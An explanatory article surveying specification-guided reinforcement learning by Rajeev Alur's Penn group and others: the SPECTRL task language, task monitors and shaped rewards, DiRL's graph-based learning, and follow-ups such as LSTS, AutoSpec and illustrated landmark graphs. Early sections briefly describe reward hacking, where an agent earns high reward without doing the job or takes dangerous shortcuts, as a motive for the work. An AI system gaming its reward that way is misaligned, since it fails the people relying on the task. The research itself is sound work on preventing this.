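# Rajeev Alur's Students and Collaborators and Specification-Guided Learning

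## The people, the problem and the SPECTRL language

Specification-guided reinforcement learning trains robots and other automated agents on tasks that the designer describes with a logical formula instead of a numerical reward. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), has developed methods for it with students and colleagues since 2019. Alur's background is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that states precisely what a system should do and proves that it does so. The group's work includes SPECTRL, a small language for describing tasks, and DiRL, an algorithm that learns a task in parts. Related research at Penn produced Verisig, a tool for proving that a neural network controller is safe.

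### The trouble with rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward behaviour that earns more. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue that whoever writes the function that sets the rewards must both state what the agent should accomplish and choose rewards that will help it learn. In their example, the designer of a warehouse robot that carries boxes must decide when the robot earns its reward and how heavily to penalise a collision relative to the reward for a delivery, although neither decision is really about what the task is.

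In Communications of the ACM (2026), the same four researchers point out that a robot rewarded only for avoiding obstacles may never move, while one rewarded too much for reaching its goal may take dangerous shortcuts. This kind of failure, in which an agent collects a high reward without doing the job, is usually called reward hacking. Jothimurugan's doctoral dissertation, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lists it among the reasons for looking beyond hand-written rewards.

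A standard reward function also has no memory, because it takes only the present state and action as input. Suppose a robot must go to a point and then return to where it started. Halfway along, the right direction depends on whether it has already reached that point, and the reward function cannot account for this unless the designer adds a variable that records progress. With a formula, the user doesn't have to add one. The formula for the warehouse robot could be "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a project page from Penn's ASSET Center, gives the example of a cooking robot that should always avoid spilling and eventually have cooked pasta.

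Their methods help most when a task has several stages or choices. The four researchers concede in Communications of the ACM that a formula adds little when the whole task is to get to one hard-to-reach place, because a reward can specify that task just as easily.

### Four definitions and an example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of the agent's surroundings: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The learner does not know these probabilities and has to discover their effects by trying things. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. A specification $\phi$ is a logical formula that is either true or false of any run $\zeta$ of the system, and it is true exactly when the run accomplishes the task. The satisfaction probability of a policy $\pi$ is the chance that a run it produces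 makes the formula true:

$$J^{\phi}(\pi) = \Pr_{\zeta \sim \mathcal{D}_\pi}[\zeta \text{ satisfies } \phi],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is the distribution of runs that the policy generates. The aim is to find the policy with the highest such probability.

A robot is at a junction with the specification "eventually reach the charging dock". If it turns left, it reaches the dock half the time and otherwise ends up in a room it cannot leave. If it turns right, it enters a waiting area, where each step takes it to the dock with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a four-state environment of this shape in their tutorial. The satisfaction probability is 0.5 for turning left and 1 for turning right, since with unlimited time the robot eventually reaches the dock from the waiting area.

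A deadline can change which turn is better. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five steps in total, the robot that turns right has four chances to leave the waiting area, so its satisfaction probability is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34, and turning left is better. With eleven steps, the probability rises to about 0.65 and turning right is better again. SPECTRL handles tasks with this kind of deadline (a finite horizon), for which learning algorithms can offer guarantees that they lack for tasks without one.

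### Who did what

Kishor Jothimurugan was Alur's doctoral student and the first author of the papers on SPECTRL and DiRL. In the 2023 dissertation, Jothimurugan describes starting with a background mainly in formal methods and credits Osbert Bastani with much of the reinforcement learning work that followed. Bastani, who is on Penn's computer science faculty and works on trustworthy machine learning, served on the dissertation committee with George Pappas, Sampath Kannan and Thomas Henzinger. By 2025 Jothimurugan had moved to the investment firm Two Sigma.

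Suguman Bansal joined later. Bansal's curriculum vitae lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Penn, with Alur as mentor, from July 2020 to August 2022, and an assistant professorship at the Georgia Institute of Technology from January 2023. Bansal is therefore a co-author of DiRL but not of SPECTRL, which came out before the fellowship. Pappas, a professor of electrical and systems engineering, and Insup Lee are Alur's faculty colleagues at Penn. Neither was Alur's student, and both had their own research on temporal logic or safe control.

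Some of the influence ran toward Alur's group. SPECTRL grades how well a run satisfies a formula, and the SPECTRL paper cites earlier work for that idea, including a 2009 paper by Georgios Fainekos and Pappas on the robustness of temporal logic specifications. In 2019, the same year SPECTRL appeared, Pappas and Lee also co-authored a separate method for learning from temporal logic, with Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig as first author and without Alur.

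The group has put much effort into teaching the subject. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2023) proposed a 105-minute tutorial for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference and expected 50 to 100 people. They had already given parts of it at a Dagstuhl seminar, at the Simons Institute and at a workshop of the 2022 Federated Logic Conference. The reading list on the *AAAI Tutorial on Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* page includes the group's papers and other people's work on topics such as reward machines and translating temporal logic into rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues followed with a written tutorial at the NeuS conference on neuro-symbolic systems in May 2025, and Pappas was one of the editors of the proceedings. The February 2026 article in Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the main professional society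 for computing, reached a much more general readership.

Alur also directs Penn's ASSET Center, which works on safe, explainable and trustworthy AI. The center's project on specification-guided learning includes Dinesh Jayaraman, a robotics researcher. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) presents a joint project with Alur, Bastani and Eric Wong that applies logical specifications to robots that work from camera images.

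The dissertation, both tutorials, the magazine article and the ASSET project are all titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Ambadkar's thesis has the same title but comes from a different institution, Pennsylvania State University. Its abstract also gives reward hacking as a motive.

### The language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL, having presented the work at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. The name stands for "specifying tasks for reinforcement learning". Their running example is a flying robot that must reach a point $q$ (to take a photograph, say), then reach a point $p$ where its owner is waiting, while it avoids a building $O$ and keeps some fuel in reserve. In SPECTRL the task reads:

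$$\texttt{achieve}\ (\text{reach } q;\ \text{reach } p)\ \texttt{ensuring}\ (\text{avoid } O \wedge \text{fuel} > 0)$$

SPECTRL specifications are built from predicates, which are statements about a single state, such as "the robot is within distance 1 of $q$". The user can define any predicate that a program can evaluate on a state, and can join predicates with "and" and "or". Four constructs turn predicates into tasks. Each has a true-or-false meaning and a numerical one, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and larger when it does so by a wider margin.

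| Construct | A run satisfies it when | Graded value |
|---|---|---|
| achieve $b$ | some state in the run satisfies $b$ | the highest value of $b$ along the run |
| $\phi$ ensuring $b$ | the run satisfies $\phi$ and every state satisfies $b$ | the lowest of $\phi$'s value and all the values of $b$ |
| $\phi_1; \phi_2$ | a first part of the run satisfies $\phi_1$ and the rest satisfies $\phi_2$ | the lower of the two parts' values, at the best place to split the run |
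| $\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$ | the run satisfies at least one of them | the higher of the two values |

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic for statements about sequences of events. The later tutorials write "eventually" in place of "achieve". The constructs can be nested, so a constraint can cover the whole task or only one stage of it. SPECTRL leaves out much of what LTL can express, such as the requirement that something happen infinitely often. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani accepted this restriction because it let them generate helpful rewards automatically.

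The grades start from numbers that the user supplies for the basic predicates. For "reach $q$" the paper uses $1 - d_\infty(s, q)$, where $d_\infty$ is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the value is 1 at $q$ and falls to zero at the edge of the target region. For "avoid $O$" it uses the distance to $O$, and for fuel the amount left. An "and" takes the minimum and an "or" takes the maximum. This puts metres and litres on one scale, so the choice of units matters. A "reach" value can never exceed 1, so if a robot has plenty of fuel and stays far from the building, its grade depends only on how accurately it reaches its targets.

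### The task monitor

The graded value of a whole formula is computed from a finished run by considering every way of dividing the run into stages and taking the best one. Using this value alone as the reward would leave a robot with no way to track which stage it is in during the run. SPECTRL therefore compiles each formula into a task monitor, a finite automaton with some added memory, much as a text-search program compiles a search pattern.

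For the example task the monitor has four states. In the first, the robot has not yet reached $q$. The second and third cover the time between reaching $q$ and reaching $p$, with the third serving as a checkpoint before the next stage, and the fourth means that the robot has reached $p$. The added memory consists of four registers, each of which holds a real number:

- $x_1$ records how well the robot reached $q$, at the moment that stage ends.
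- $x_2$ does the same for $p$.
- $x_3$ keeps the shortest distance to the building so far.
- $x_4$ keeps the lowest fuel level so far.

Suppose the robot passes within 0.4 of $q$ and the monitor moves on at that point. Then $x_1 = 0.6$. On its way it comes no closer than 1.2 to the building, and it never has fewer than 3 units of fuel, so $x_3 = 1.2$ and $x_4 = 3$. It finishes 0.6 away from $p$, which gives $x_2 = 0.4$. The reward is the minimum of the four:

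$$\min\{0.6,\ 0.4,\ 1.2,\ 3\} = 0.4.$$

The robot has to finish nearer to $p$ to score higher. More fuel would not help, and neither would a better pass at $q$ until $x_2$ rises above 0.6. If the robot had touched the building, $x_3$ would have dropped to zero and stayed there, so nothing the robot did later could have made the reward positive.

There may be several points when a stage could count as finished. A robot that enters the target region around $q$ at a distance of 0.9 could move on at once with $x_1 = 0.1$, or first fly closer and record a higher value, using more time and fuel. SPECTRL leaves this decision to the policy. The learning algorithm works in an enlarged MDP, whose states combine the robot's own state, the monitor's state and the register values, and whose actions combine a physical movement with a choice of monitor transition. The physics are unchanged. Jothimurugan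 and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when some sequence of monitor transitions for it ends with a positive reward.

The policy is a set of small neural networks, one for each monitor state, so the robot can behave differently at the same spot depending on which stage it has reached. After training, the monitor remains part of the policy and serves as its memory.

### The shaped reward

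In the enlarged MDP as described so far, a run that never reaches the monitor's final state has a reward of minus infinity, however near it came. A beginner fails almost every time and would learn nothing from that. SPECTRL replaces the reward of such incomplete runs with a shaped one, which gives credit for progress:

$$\tilde{R}_s = \max_{j}\, \alpha(s_j, q_T, v_j) + 2C_u\,(d_{q_T} - D) + C_\ell.$$

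Here $q_T$ is the monitor state in which the run ended. The function $\alpha$ measures how close the robot was to triggering the next transition, and the maximum is taken over the time since it entered $q_T$. The number of transitions on the longest path from the start to $q_T$ is $d_{q_T}$, and $D$ is the largest such number in the monitor. $C_u$ is an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$ is a lower bound on the reward of any run that reaches the final state. These runs keep their original reward.

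As a made-up example, let $C_u = 10$ and $C_\ell = -5$; the example monitor has $D = 3$. A robot that comes no closer than 4 to $q$ has $\alpha = 1 - 4 = -3$ and a shaped reward of $-3 - 60 - 5 = -68$. If it comes within 2, it gets $-66$, so the reward rises as it gets closer. A robot that has passed $q$ and waits in the third monitor state, still 8 away from $p$, gets $-7 - 20 - 5 = -32$. The jump between stages always outweighs any difference in closeness within a stage, and every completed run scores above every incomplete one.

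The theorem behind this is that a run with a higher reward than another before shaping still has a higher reward afterwards, and that an incomplete run ending at a later stage of the monitor never scores below one ending at an earlier stage. In a deterministic environment, where a policy always produces the same run, this guarantees that the best policy stays the best. The guarantee does not extend to environments with randomness, because a policy's value is then an average over many runs, and shaping can change the order of the averages even when it preserves the order of the individual rewards. For such environments, the paper gives only experimental results.

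When outcomes are random, a policy with a higher average grade can also have a lower probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose one policy always completes the task with a grade of 0.2, while another completes it nine times in ten with a grade of 0.9 and clips the building one time in ten, for a grade of 0. Their average grades are 0.2 and 0.81, so a learner that maximises the average prefers the second policy, although only the first always satisfies the specification.

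### The 2019 experiments

The main tests used a simulated robot that moved in a plane with random noise, so the optimality guarantee did not cover them. The robot started at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and had 40 time steps. A square obstacle covered the area from 4 to 6 in both coordinates. Fuel use grew with speed and with distance from the vertical axis. Going straight up to (5, 10) would have used 5 of the 7 units, but that path ran through the obstacle.

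Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote seven specifications for this robot, all of which required it to avoid the obstacle. The first required it to reach (5, 10), and the second added the fuel constraint. The third required it to reach (5, 10) and come back. The fourth required it to reach either of two intermediate points and then a final one. The remaining three were tours of three, four and five points in a fixed order.

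The SPECTRL paper compares its method with two existing ones. TLTL, by Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta (2017), also starts from a temporal logic formula but uses the graded value directly as the reward, with no task monitor. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), by Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu (2018), lets the user state an objective and safety constraints separately. The paper also compares SPECTRL with a version that has reward shaping switched off.

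On the first five specifications, SPECTRL came close to a 100% satisfaction probability in all five training runs, and on the two longest tours it did so in four of the five. TLTL did about as well on the first, third and fourth specifications, at least in some runs, though it learned more slowly on two of them. CCE did worse when the specification included the fuel constraint as well as the obstacle. TLTL and CCE both did poorly on the three tours because their policies were single networks that took only the robot's current state as input, and at (5, 0) the right move depends on whether the robot has already visited (5, 10). Without shaping, SPECTRL learned only if it found a complete run by chance, which hurt its performance most on the tours.

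In a separate cart-pole test, the task was to move a cart right and then back left without letting the pole on top fall. SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE did not learn it.

These are good results on small problems, but they call for some caution. The plots leave out the best and worst of the five runs and average the other three, so they omit the one run that fell short on each of the longest tours. On the tours, SPECTRL also had two things TLTL lacked, a memory and a shaped reward. The version without shaping shows that shaping mattered. No experiment gave TLTL the monitor's state as an extra input, so it is unclear how much a memory alone would have improved its results.

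The comparison left out reward machines, the most obvious rival with a memory, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith had introduced in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task and switches between reward functions as the task advances. The SPECTRL paper acknowledges the close resemblance to its task monitors but names two differences. The user of a reward machine writes the automaton and its rewards by hand, while SPECTRL derives both from a formula. A reward machine also has no registers to store a number such as the lowest fuel level so far. The two are best seen as similar ideas developed at about the same time.

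The 2019 paper also reported that the number of training samples grew at an acceptable rate as the tours got longer. Alur and colleagues were later less positive, writing in their AAAI proposal that turning a whole specification into one reward scales poorly as specifications become more complex. They attributed this to reinforcement learning algorithms being greedy, meaning that they tend to choose whatever completes the current stage soonest, even when that makes the next stage harder.

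## DiRL: learning a task in parts, and how others changed it

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiRL as a remedy for this greediness. The algorithm splits a task into short pieces, trains a separate policy for each piece and plans a route through them. The paper's running example is a square of nine connected rooms. A robot starts in the bottom-left room. It must reach either the top-left room, $S_1$, or the bottom-right room, $S_2$, and then go to the top-right room, $S_3$, without touching an obstacle. The obstacle lies on the way to $S_1$. The way to $S_2$ is clear, but walls block the direct way from $S_2$ to $S_3$.

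A single reward for the whole task tends to lead the robot into the wrong room. Under SPECTRL's shaped reward, the robot earns reward as soon as it enters $S_2$, the easier room to reach, and encounters the walls only afterwards. To recover, it would have to give up a reward it already knows how to collect and practise a harder first stage, with nothing in the reward to indicate that this stage leads to a better outcome.

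### From a formula to a graph

DiRL begins by turning the specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of states. Each edge stands for a reach-avoid task, which is to get from one region to the next while staying out of unsafe states. The graph has one starting vertex, one or more final vertices and no loops. Each SPECTRL construct has its own rule for building it:

- "Achieve $b$" produces two vertices, the start and the region where $b$ holds, with an edge between them.
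- "$\phi$ ensuring $b$" keeps the graph of $\phi$ but allows only runs in which $b$ holds throughout.
- "$\phi_1; \phi_2$" links the final vertices of the first graph to the vertices that come directly after the start in the second.
- "$\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$" merges the starting vertices of the two graphs.

The nine-room task becomes a graph with four vertices and four edges: start to $S_1$, start to $S_2$, $S_1$ to $S_3$ and $S_2$ to $S_3$. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph to a final vertex. They also show that the graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators.

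The graph depends only on the formula, so it includes the edge from $S_2$ to $S_3$, which the walls make nearly useless. The learner has to find out by trial how hard each edge is.

### Searching and training together

DiRL expresses the difficulty of an edge $e$ from region $u$ as a cost:

$$c(e) = -\log P(e; \pi_e, \eta_u).$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the policy trained for the edge, $\eta_u$ is the distribution of states in which it starts, and $P$ is the probability that it safely reaches the next region. An edge that always succeeds has zero weight, and less reliable edges have larger weights. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph, can search for this path.

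The obvious plan would be to train a policy for every edge and then search. That wastes effort on edges that no good route uses. It also leaves open where each policy should start. If the robot always enters a room by the same door, a policy trained from random points in that room may do badly from the doorway. DiRL therefore trains during the search:

1. It picks the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
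2. If that vertex is final, it stops and returns the policies along the path.
3. Otherwise, it runs those policies and records the states in which they enter the region.
4. It trains one policy for each edge that leaves the vertex, starting from the recorded states, estimates each success probability by sampling, and goes back to step 1.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. The basic reward is 1 for completing the edge safely and 0 otherwise. A shaped version adds the graded value of the target predicate to a penalty for unsafe states.

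Suppose the success probabilities are as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to $S_1$ | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| start to $S_2$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| $S_1$ to goal | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| $S_2$ to goal | 0.05 | 3.00 |

DiRL trains the two edges that leave the start and expands $S_2$ first, because it is closer. The edge from $S_2$ to the goal has a low success probability, which puts the goal at a distance of 3.05. DiRL then expands $S_1$, the nearest unprocessed vertex, at a distance of 0.11. The goal is only 0.33 from the start through $S_1$, so DiRL returns that route, with a success probability of $0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. A greedy learner that settled on $S_2$ would succeed about 5% of the time.

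DiRL trains all four edges in this example, but with more options it can skip some. If a third room were reachable with probability 0.60, its cost of 0.51 would already exceed 0.33, and DiRL would finish without training any edge out of that room.

For a path $\rho$ to a final vertex, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the returned policy satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{the run satisfies } \phi] \geq \exp(-c(\rho)).$$

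The proof multiplies the probability of completing the first edge by the probability of completing the second from wherever the first one ended, and so on. This works because each policy's success probability is defined over the states that the earlier policies reach. The result is a lower bound because a run can also satisfy the formula by luck, for instance by missing $S_1$ but happening to reach the goal through $S_2$. The theorem concerns true probabilities, whereas DiRL uses estimates. The theorem also does not show that the returned policy is close to the best one.

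### The 2021 experiments

The main tests took place in a simulated building with 16 rooms, where the robot chose a speed and a direction at each step. Jothimurugan and colleagues built five specifications out of segments. In each segment, the robot had to reach a diagonally opposite room by way of either of the two other corners while avoiding obstacles. The shortest specification was half a segment, the next a full segment, and the longest a chain of four.

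Over ten runs, DiRL quickly learned good policies for all five specifications, while no rival method succeeded beyond the second. The number of samples DiRL needed for a given success probability grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, as one would expect if each edge takes about the same effort to learn. DiRL also handled all five specifications in a version of the building with many blocked doors.

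The other test used Fetch, a simulated robot arm whose state consists of 25 numbers. The arm had to move its gripper to a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a goal. The goal was random in one task and fixed in another. The third and hardest task let the arm choose between two sequences of goals. DiRL learned all three tasks over five runs, though the third took longer, and the other methods were ineffective.

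The researchers compared DiRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, two algorithms for reward machines (QRM and HRM), and R-AVI, another planning method from Alur's group. They wrote their own version of TLTL and used public code for the rest. They encoded the tasks as reward machines by hand, with continuous rewards. They also gave R-AVI the abstract graph that DiRL had built and plotted only its chance of reaching the final region, which can overstate its success. Baseline episodes were long enough to cover the longest path through the graph, plus some extra steps.

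DiRL had an advantage in this mostly fair comparison because it could begin an episode in the middle of the task, from a stored state. SPECTRL, TLTL and the reward-machine methods had to work through the earlier stages each time. DiRL's sample counts cover only the training of edge policies. A robot that cannot restart at will would need more steps to reach the start of each edge.

The nine-room tests are the most direct evidence about greediness. Most methods did reasonably well when the task was just to reach $S_1$ or $S_2$. When the researchers added $S_3$ as a second stage, every baseline except R-AVI failed, and after they also added the obstacle, no baseline learned the task.

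### Restarts, regions and changing costs

A simulator can return a robot to any state it has visited, but this is usually impossible in a real warehouse. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest starting from the beginning, running the policies already learned until the robot reaches the right region, and training from there. If the robot fails on the way, it tries again. Training therefore takes longer when the path is longer or the earlier policies are less reliable. If those policies succeed half the time, half of the trips produce no training on the new edge.

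DiRL also follows a single route from each region, regardless of the state in which the robot enters it. For example, if a room has a partition down the middle, robots that enter on the left might do best to leave through one neighbouring room, and robots that enter on the right through another, but DiRL sends both the same way. Its designers acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

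Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest path only when the edge weights are fixed. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on how the robot arrived. Suppose one path reaches a room with probability 0.95 but leaves the robot in an awkward corner, from which the next edge succeeds with probability 0.5. Another path reaches the same room with probability 0.90 and leaves the robot in a good position, from which the next edge would succeed with probability 0.9. DiRL takes the first path, trains the next edge once from the awkward corner, and ends up with an overall success probability of 0.475. The second path would have given 0.81. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore call the search order a heuristic.

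### LSTS: less training on poor edges

DiRL's user sets the amount of training for each edge in advance, and DiRL uses all of it even when a policy makes no progress. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the SPECTRL formula and its graph but replaced the search. Their method, LSTS, treats the choice of edge much like a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide coins among slot machines with unknown payouts.

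A program known as the teacher holds a score $Q_e$ for each edge that is open for training. It usually picks the edge with the highest score and sometimes picks one at random. A learner known as the student trains on that edge for a short spell and earns an average return $g$, after which the teacher updates the score:

$$Q_e \leftarrow \alpha g + (1-\alpha) Q_e.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the latest result. Once a policy passes a success threshold and stops improving, LSTS opens the edges that leave the region the policy reaches. It also discards any other edges that are useful only for reaching that region. LSTS does not need restarts from arbitrary states, because the student uses its finished policies to reach the start of the next edge.

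The main test was a grid world in which the agent had to fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. Over ten trials, LSTS needed an average of 2.72 million interactions with the environment, against 5.47 million for DiRL, with nearly the same success rates (96% and 94%). Some of that saving came from stopping early, since DiRL needed only 4.06 million when Shukla and colleagues let it stop training an edge at the same threshold. By their own figures, LSTS saved about half the interactions compared with DiRL, or a third compared with the early-stopping version, which is far less than the "orders of magnitude" they write of.

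LSTS also learned faster than that improved version on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated arm. On a longer search-and-rescue task with 24 possible paths, LSTS reached 87% success after 8.6 million interactions. The published comparison for that task does not include DiRL.

DiRL searches for the most reliable path, while LSTS accepts the first one that is reliable enough and drops the alternatives. Shukla and colleagues suggest that a later version could sample the alternatives less often instead of dropping them. They also note that LSTS cannot create a path if the specification contains no feasible one.

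### AutoSpec: repairing the formula

A formula can describe a task correctly but guide learning poorly. A target region may include a room with no way out, for example, or two regions may be too far apart for a single policy to learn to cross between them. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma address this with AutoSpec in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. AutoSpec runs on top of an algorithm such as DiRL. When the policy for an edge falls short of a chosen success probability, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries four repairs in order, from the smallest change to the largest.

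| Repair | Change to the edge | Success in a nine-room test |
|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Shrinks the target to the part that runs actually reached, and marks places where runs failed as unsafe | 15% to 85% (target); 30% to 75% (unsafe places) |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | 20% to 90% |
| PastRefine | Separates starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the former | 40% to 80% |
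| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target | 0% on the direct path, which was blocked; the detour made success possible |

PastRefine also partly solves DiRL's problem with regions whose states need different treatment, because it can separate out the states from which an edge works.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the repairs are sound, meaning that every run that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original. Each repair makes a region smaller, adds a stop, or adds a detour that obeys the original safety rule. A repair can make a task easier to learn, but it cannot raise the best satisfaction probability that any policy could achieve, because the repaired formula is at least as strict as the original. The method is not complete, so it may fail to find a useful repair even where one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to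 the problem being undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

Their largest test had 100 rooms and a specification with two choices along the way. With DiRL as the underlying learner, AutoSpec raised the satisfaction probability from near zero to about 60%. It failed with LSTS because LSTS had spread its training over many edges, and the later ones never produced a successful run that AutoSpec could use to work out a repair. In this one environment, at least, the sparing use of samples that helped LSTS on a small grid hurt it on a long task.

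In a further test, the researchers used a different random layout of walls and regions for each of five runs. DiRL alone reached about 20%. DiRL with AutoSpec reached about 60% according to the main text, but about 50% according to the appendix. AutoSpec raised the average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds because it trained four to seven extra edges per run.

### Examples in place of code

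All these methods need a program that checks whether a state satisfies a predicate. For the Fetch arm, "holding the block" meant that a formula combining the gripper's distance from the block with the width of its opening gave a value below a threshold. Somebody has to write that formula, and a robot that sees only camera images may not have the measurements it requires.

*Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) replaces the code with examples. The team, all at Penn, includes Alur and Jayaraman, and credits DiRL's abstract graph as the direct inspiration. A person draws a graph of landmarks, such as "start", "block A grasped" and "blocks stacked", and supplies a few observations of each. To illustrate a grasp, the person can close the gripper around the block and let the robot's sensors record the result.

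Their algorithm, ILG-Learn, trains each edge policy to reach states that resemble the examples. The person then answers yes or no to whether each trial run succeeded, and these answers give the success probability. As in DiRL, the cost of a path is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training for a later edge starts by running the earlier policies, so ILG-Learn does not need restarts either.

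In a simulated task of stacking block A on block B, ILG-Learn succeeded 97.5% of the time with ten examples per landmark. Without intermediate landmarks, the same example-based learner succeeded 5% of the time with 100 examples of the finished stack and 39% with 1,000. In another version, the robot could stack the blocks in either order, but block A hid block B from its simulated camera. ILG-Learn selected grasping A first in all five trials and reached 95% success. When the graph forced it to begin with B, success fell to 15%.

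ILG-Learn depends heavily on the choice of landmarks. In a large maze, it succeeded almost every time with closely spaced landmarks and never with widely spaced ones. But too many landmarks can slow learning. In a smaller maze, learning with the denser graph took about seven times as many steps, although it ended with 100% success, compared with 80% for the sparser graph. Watson and colleagues recommend erring on the side of more landmarks.

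The method also needs many answers from the teacher. The task with two stacking orders took about 360 yes-or-no answers per trial, given by a script that never made mistakes instead of a human. An attempt to train a classifier to give the answers did not work reliably. The tests used coordinates and simulated object detections, so they do not yet show that the method works from raw images.

Illustrated landmark graphs also can't express everything that SPECTRL can. They have no safety constraints on their edges, and under the formal definition a run succeeds as soon as it reaches a final landmark, whether or not it passed through the others. Jayaraman lists safety constraints among the planned next steps, along with graphs generated from natural language and tests on real robots.

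### Several agents

In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) combine the abstract graphs of several agents and train joint policies under DiRL's restart assumption. They then test the policies in order of average satisfaction probability until one qualifies as an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy. In *DistSPECTRL*, Eappen and Jagannathan (2022) extend SPECTRL itself to systems of many agents. They observe that it is not obvious how to use the original SPECTRL with common learning algorithms such as PPO.

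## Endless tasks and unseen tasks: two limits of the approach

SPECTRL and the methods that build on it handle tasks that end, such as delivering a box or stacking two blocks. But a patrol robot may have to keep returning to a gate for as long as it runs. LTL can express this as "always eventually at the gate". It can also express "eventually always at the gate", which means that at some point the robot stays there for good. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on a run of fixed length, both formulas mean only that the robot is at the gate at the end.

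In 2021 the group proved that the natural way to train for an endless task, turning its formula into a reward and running a standard algorithm, fails in general when the transition probabilities are unknown. They also proved that no learning algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for all such tasks.

### Why discounting can reward the wrong turn

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The designer picks the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1.

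Consider again the robot at the junction, for which turning left is an even gamble and turning right is slow but certain, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of reaching the dock at each step. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the dock. Jothimurugan and colleagues derive the two expected scores in their tutorial:

$$J(\text{left}) = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad J(\text{right}) = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

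With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, turning left scores 4.5 and turning right scores about 0.74. The reward is therefore higher for the gamble than for the turn that always completes the task.

A higher discount factor reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The two formulas imply that turning right scores higher only if $\varepsilon > (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is roughly 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.999$. Every choice of $\gamma$ fails for some smaller $\varepsilon$, so a designer who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can't tell whether $\gamma$ is high enough.

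In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no choice of reward and discount factor leads to the best policy for all probabilities, even if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their proof uses a similar junction and assumes, for contradiction, that such a choice exists.

1. Let the left turn always reach the dock, and let the waiting area have no exit. The reward must then give the left turn a higher score, by some margin.
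2. Because of the discount, almost all of any score comes from the first $t$ steps, for some $t$.
3. Now give the waiting area an exit so unlikely that the robot will almost certainly still be waiting after $t$ steps. The score for turning right barely changes, although the robot is now certain to reach the dock eventually.
4. Finally, let the left turn fail very occasionally. It still has the higher score, but it is no longer the best policy.

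For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after step 100 together add less than 0.0003 to the discounted total. If the exit opens once in 100,000 steps on average, the robot is still waiting at step 100 in 99.9% of runs.

This difficulty does not arise for a task with a deadline. The designer can give a reward of 1 at the last step if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and the policy that maximizes expected reward then also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. This reward is sparse, which is why SPECTRL needs shaping.

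### Two worlds that look the same

With a PAC guarantee, the user knows when training can stop. The user chooses a tolerance and an acceptable risk of failure, and the algorithm must find a policy within that tolerance of the best one, failing with no more than the chosen risk. The number of samples may depend on the sizes of the environment and the formula, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

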